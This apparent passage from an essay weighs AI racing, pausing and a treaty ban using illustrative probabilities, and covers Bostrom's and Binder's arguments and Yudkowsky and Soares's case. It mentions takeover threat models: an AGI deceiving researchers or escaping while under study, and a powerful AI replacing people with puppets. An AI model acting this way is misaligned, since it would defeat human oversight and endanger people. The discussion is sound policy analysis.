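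Racing can make every launch more dangerous. Suppose it raises the careful developer's risk from 5 to 12 per cent and the rival's from 20 to 30. If the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the overall chance of a safe launch is about 81 per cent, barely better than the 80 per cent if it had stood aside and let the rival launch without a race. If it has only an even chance of winning, the figure falls to 79 per cent, which is worse than standing aside.

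One reader of Soares's work thought it was a mistake to compare AI development to an arms race, because the winner would only die sooner. The reader also thought that a cautious researcher who left an AI company would make a difference, since the best researchers are hard to replace. Someone who puts every developer's risk near 100 per cent will see little value in a slightly safer launch and much more in slowing everyone down.

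An agreement could be better than either company's launch if both would wait until the risk was 2 per cent. But a careful developer who gave up its lead to seek an agreement would need to be more than 83 per cent confident of getting one, because if the talks failed, the rival would launch at a 20 per cent risk. A developer who could negotiate without giving up its lead would lose much less if the talks failed.

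### Can safer methods raise the total risk?

Binder's rule sets a higher limit for a selfish government than for humanity, because the government is more likely to be destroyed while it waits. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the limit is about 1 per cent for humanity and 9 per cent for a government that has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year.

Binder points out that publishing a safer method could therefore do harm. Suppose the method cuts launch risk from 12 per cent to 8. The selfish government, which would have waited nearly three more years, now launches at once. If the wait would only have ended in a launch at 9 per cent, the method has still helped a little. But if there was more than about a one in five chance of reaching an agreement in those years to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent, the method has made humanity's survival less likely.

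The danger comes mainly from modest improvements that bring the risk just below a selfish actor's limit. A method that cut the risk from 12 to 2 per cent would be good for humanity even if the government launched immediately. Binder's argument therefore gives little reason to stop safety research but good reason to combine it with rules about who may launch. Without such rules, researchers who hope for near-certainty may only help someone else launch at moderate odds.

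### How could developers buy time?

Bostrom compares several ways of pausing, and the table adds a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to stop if its rivals do the same.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | How long it could last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead on safety | One developer | Until a rival catches up | Leads are short |
| Short pause once AGI exists | The leading developers or their governments | Months, perhaps a few years | Rivals may be close behind |
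| Conditional commitment | Developers willing to match one another | While everyone complies | Someone may cheat |
| National moratorium | One government | While the law remains | Work may move abroad or to the army |
| Treaty | Every country able to build advanced AI | Indefinitely | Secret projects, or a ban that never ends |

A leading developer can use its lead to pause without creating a new authority, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. Such a pause may still reduce risk if it comes at the right time. In Bostrom's scenario where safety improves very fast just after AGI arrives, three months of work at that point would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 15 per cent, whereas three months at the slower rate he uses for the years before AGI would cut it only to 19.7 per cent.

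The main reason to prefer a short, late pause is that safety research would be most productive once researchers have an AGI to study. This depends on whether they can study it safely before they know that it is aligned. If it can deceive them or escape, the most productive time for research may also be the most dangerous. A developer could also reach AGI with no lead left to use for a pause. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest computing centres were idle.

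Conditional commitments avoid the main drawback of pausing alone. In the example of the careful developer, suppose it offers to stop only if its rival also stops. If the rival accepts and keeps its word, the chance of survival is 98 per cent. If the rival refuses, the developer can still go first, with a 95 per cent chance of survival, so the offer is worth making even if the rival will probably refuse. The danger is that the rival accepts and then secretly launches a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The agreement is better than going first only if the chance of successful cheating is below about 17 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries ratified several nuclear treaties largely because they could check on one another, and hope that proofs about AI systems could provide similar reassurance.

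A national moratorium or a treaty could last much longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Badly designed rules could fill researchers' time with paperwork without reducing the real danger. Work might move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could shift work to the armed forces, which would be more secretive and more interested in weapons.

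An effective pause could create other dangers. Enforcing it might require enough surveillance to push the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended, or anyone could eventually build a superintelligence on a home computer. A resulting recession could make countries more hostile to one another. The world would also still face the risks of existing AI.

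Even campaigning for a pause could do harm. If nobody listened and no disaster followed, people might stop believing the warnings. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might unite against safety researchers.

A pause might also continue because launching always feels too soon. Bostrom compares this with a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might mostly be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they were old, younger people with the same preference might have replaced them.

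These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and no single pause could create all of them. A short pause by one company would hardly create a police state, and a treaty with strict limits on chips would let less unused computing power build up. He also accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by persuading governments to fund more safety research. The list is more useful for comparing pause designs than for rejecting pauses altogether.

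### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it, and research into better AI algorithms. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, their main argument is that developers can train an AI only in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Once it becomes far more powerful, it will have options that it never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it. Very few of the goals it might then pursue are compatible with human survival. Nobody could correct a mistake afterwards, so no country should allow anyone to build such an AI.

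The essay accepts that a takeover is plausible, but not the probability of more than 98 per cent that it attributes to Yudkowsky. It argues that AIs already follow instructions in situations unlike their training, and that the evidence is compatible with any probability of takeover between 10 and 90 per cent. That range is too wide to justify confidence in disaster, but even its low end is far above the risk that the near-certainty standard allows.

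Whether a ban is worth its dangers depends heavily on the launch risk without one. Suppose a treaty has a 60 per cent chance of holding until researchers reduce launch risk to 5 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance of collapsing, after which someone launches at the original risk. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance of permanent oppression or a permanent ban, counted as a total loss. If the original risk is 95 per cent, the treaty raises the chance of success from 5 to about 59 per cent. If the original risk is 10 per cent, it lowers the chance from 90 to 84 per cent. The treaty is better whenever the original risk is above about 19 per cent.

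If the treaty's collapse always led to disaster, because so much unused computing power had built up, the break-even risk would rise to 43 per cent. It would be higher for people who count only the living and expect a long wait. If the treaty had to hold for 30 years, and any collapse would come soon and be no worse than launching now, they should prefer the treaty only if the original risk were above about 60 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how people with the same values could disagree completely about a ban because they disagree about the danger.

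A ban would also limit alignment researchers to theory and today's models. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the eventual transition, a plan that would take decades. A ban would also postpone the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who build AGI before solving alignment may never get to use what they learn from it.
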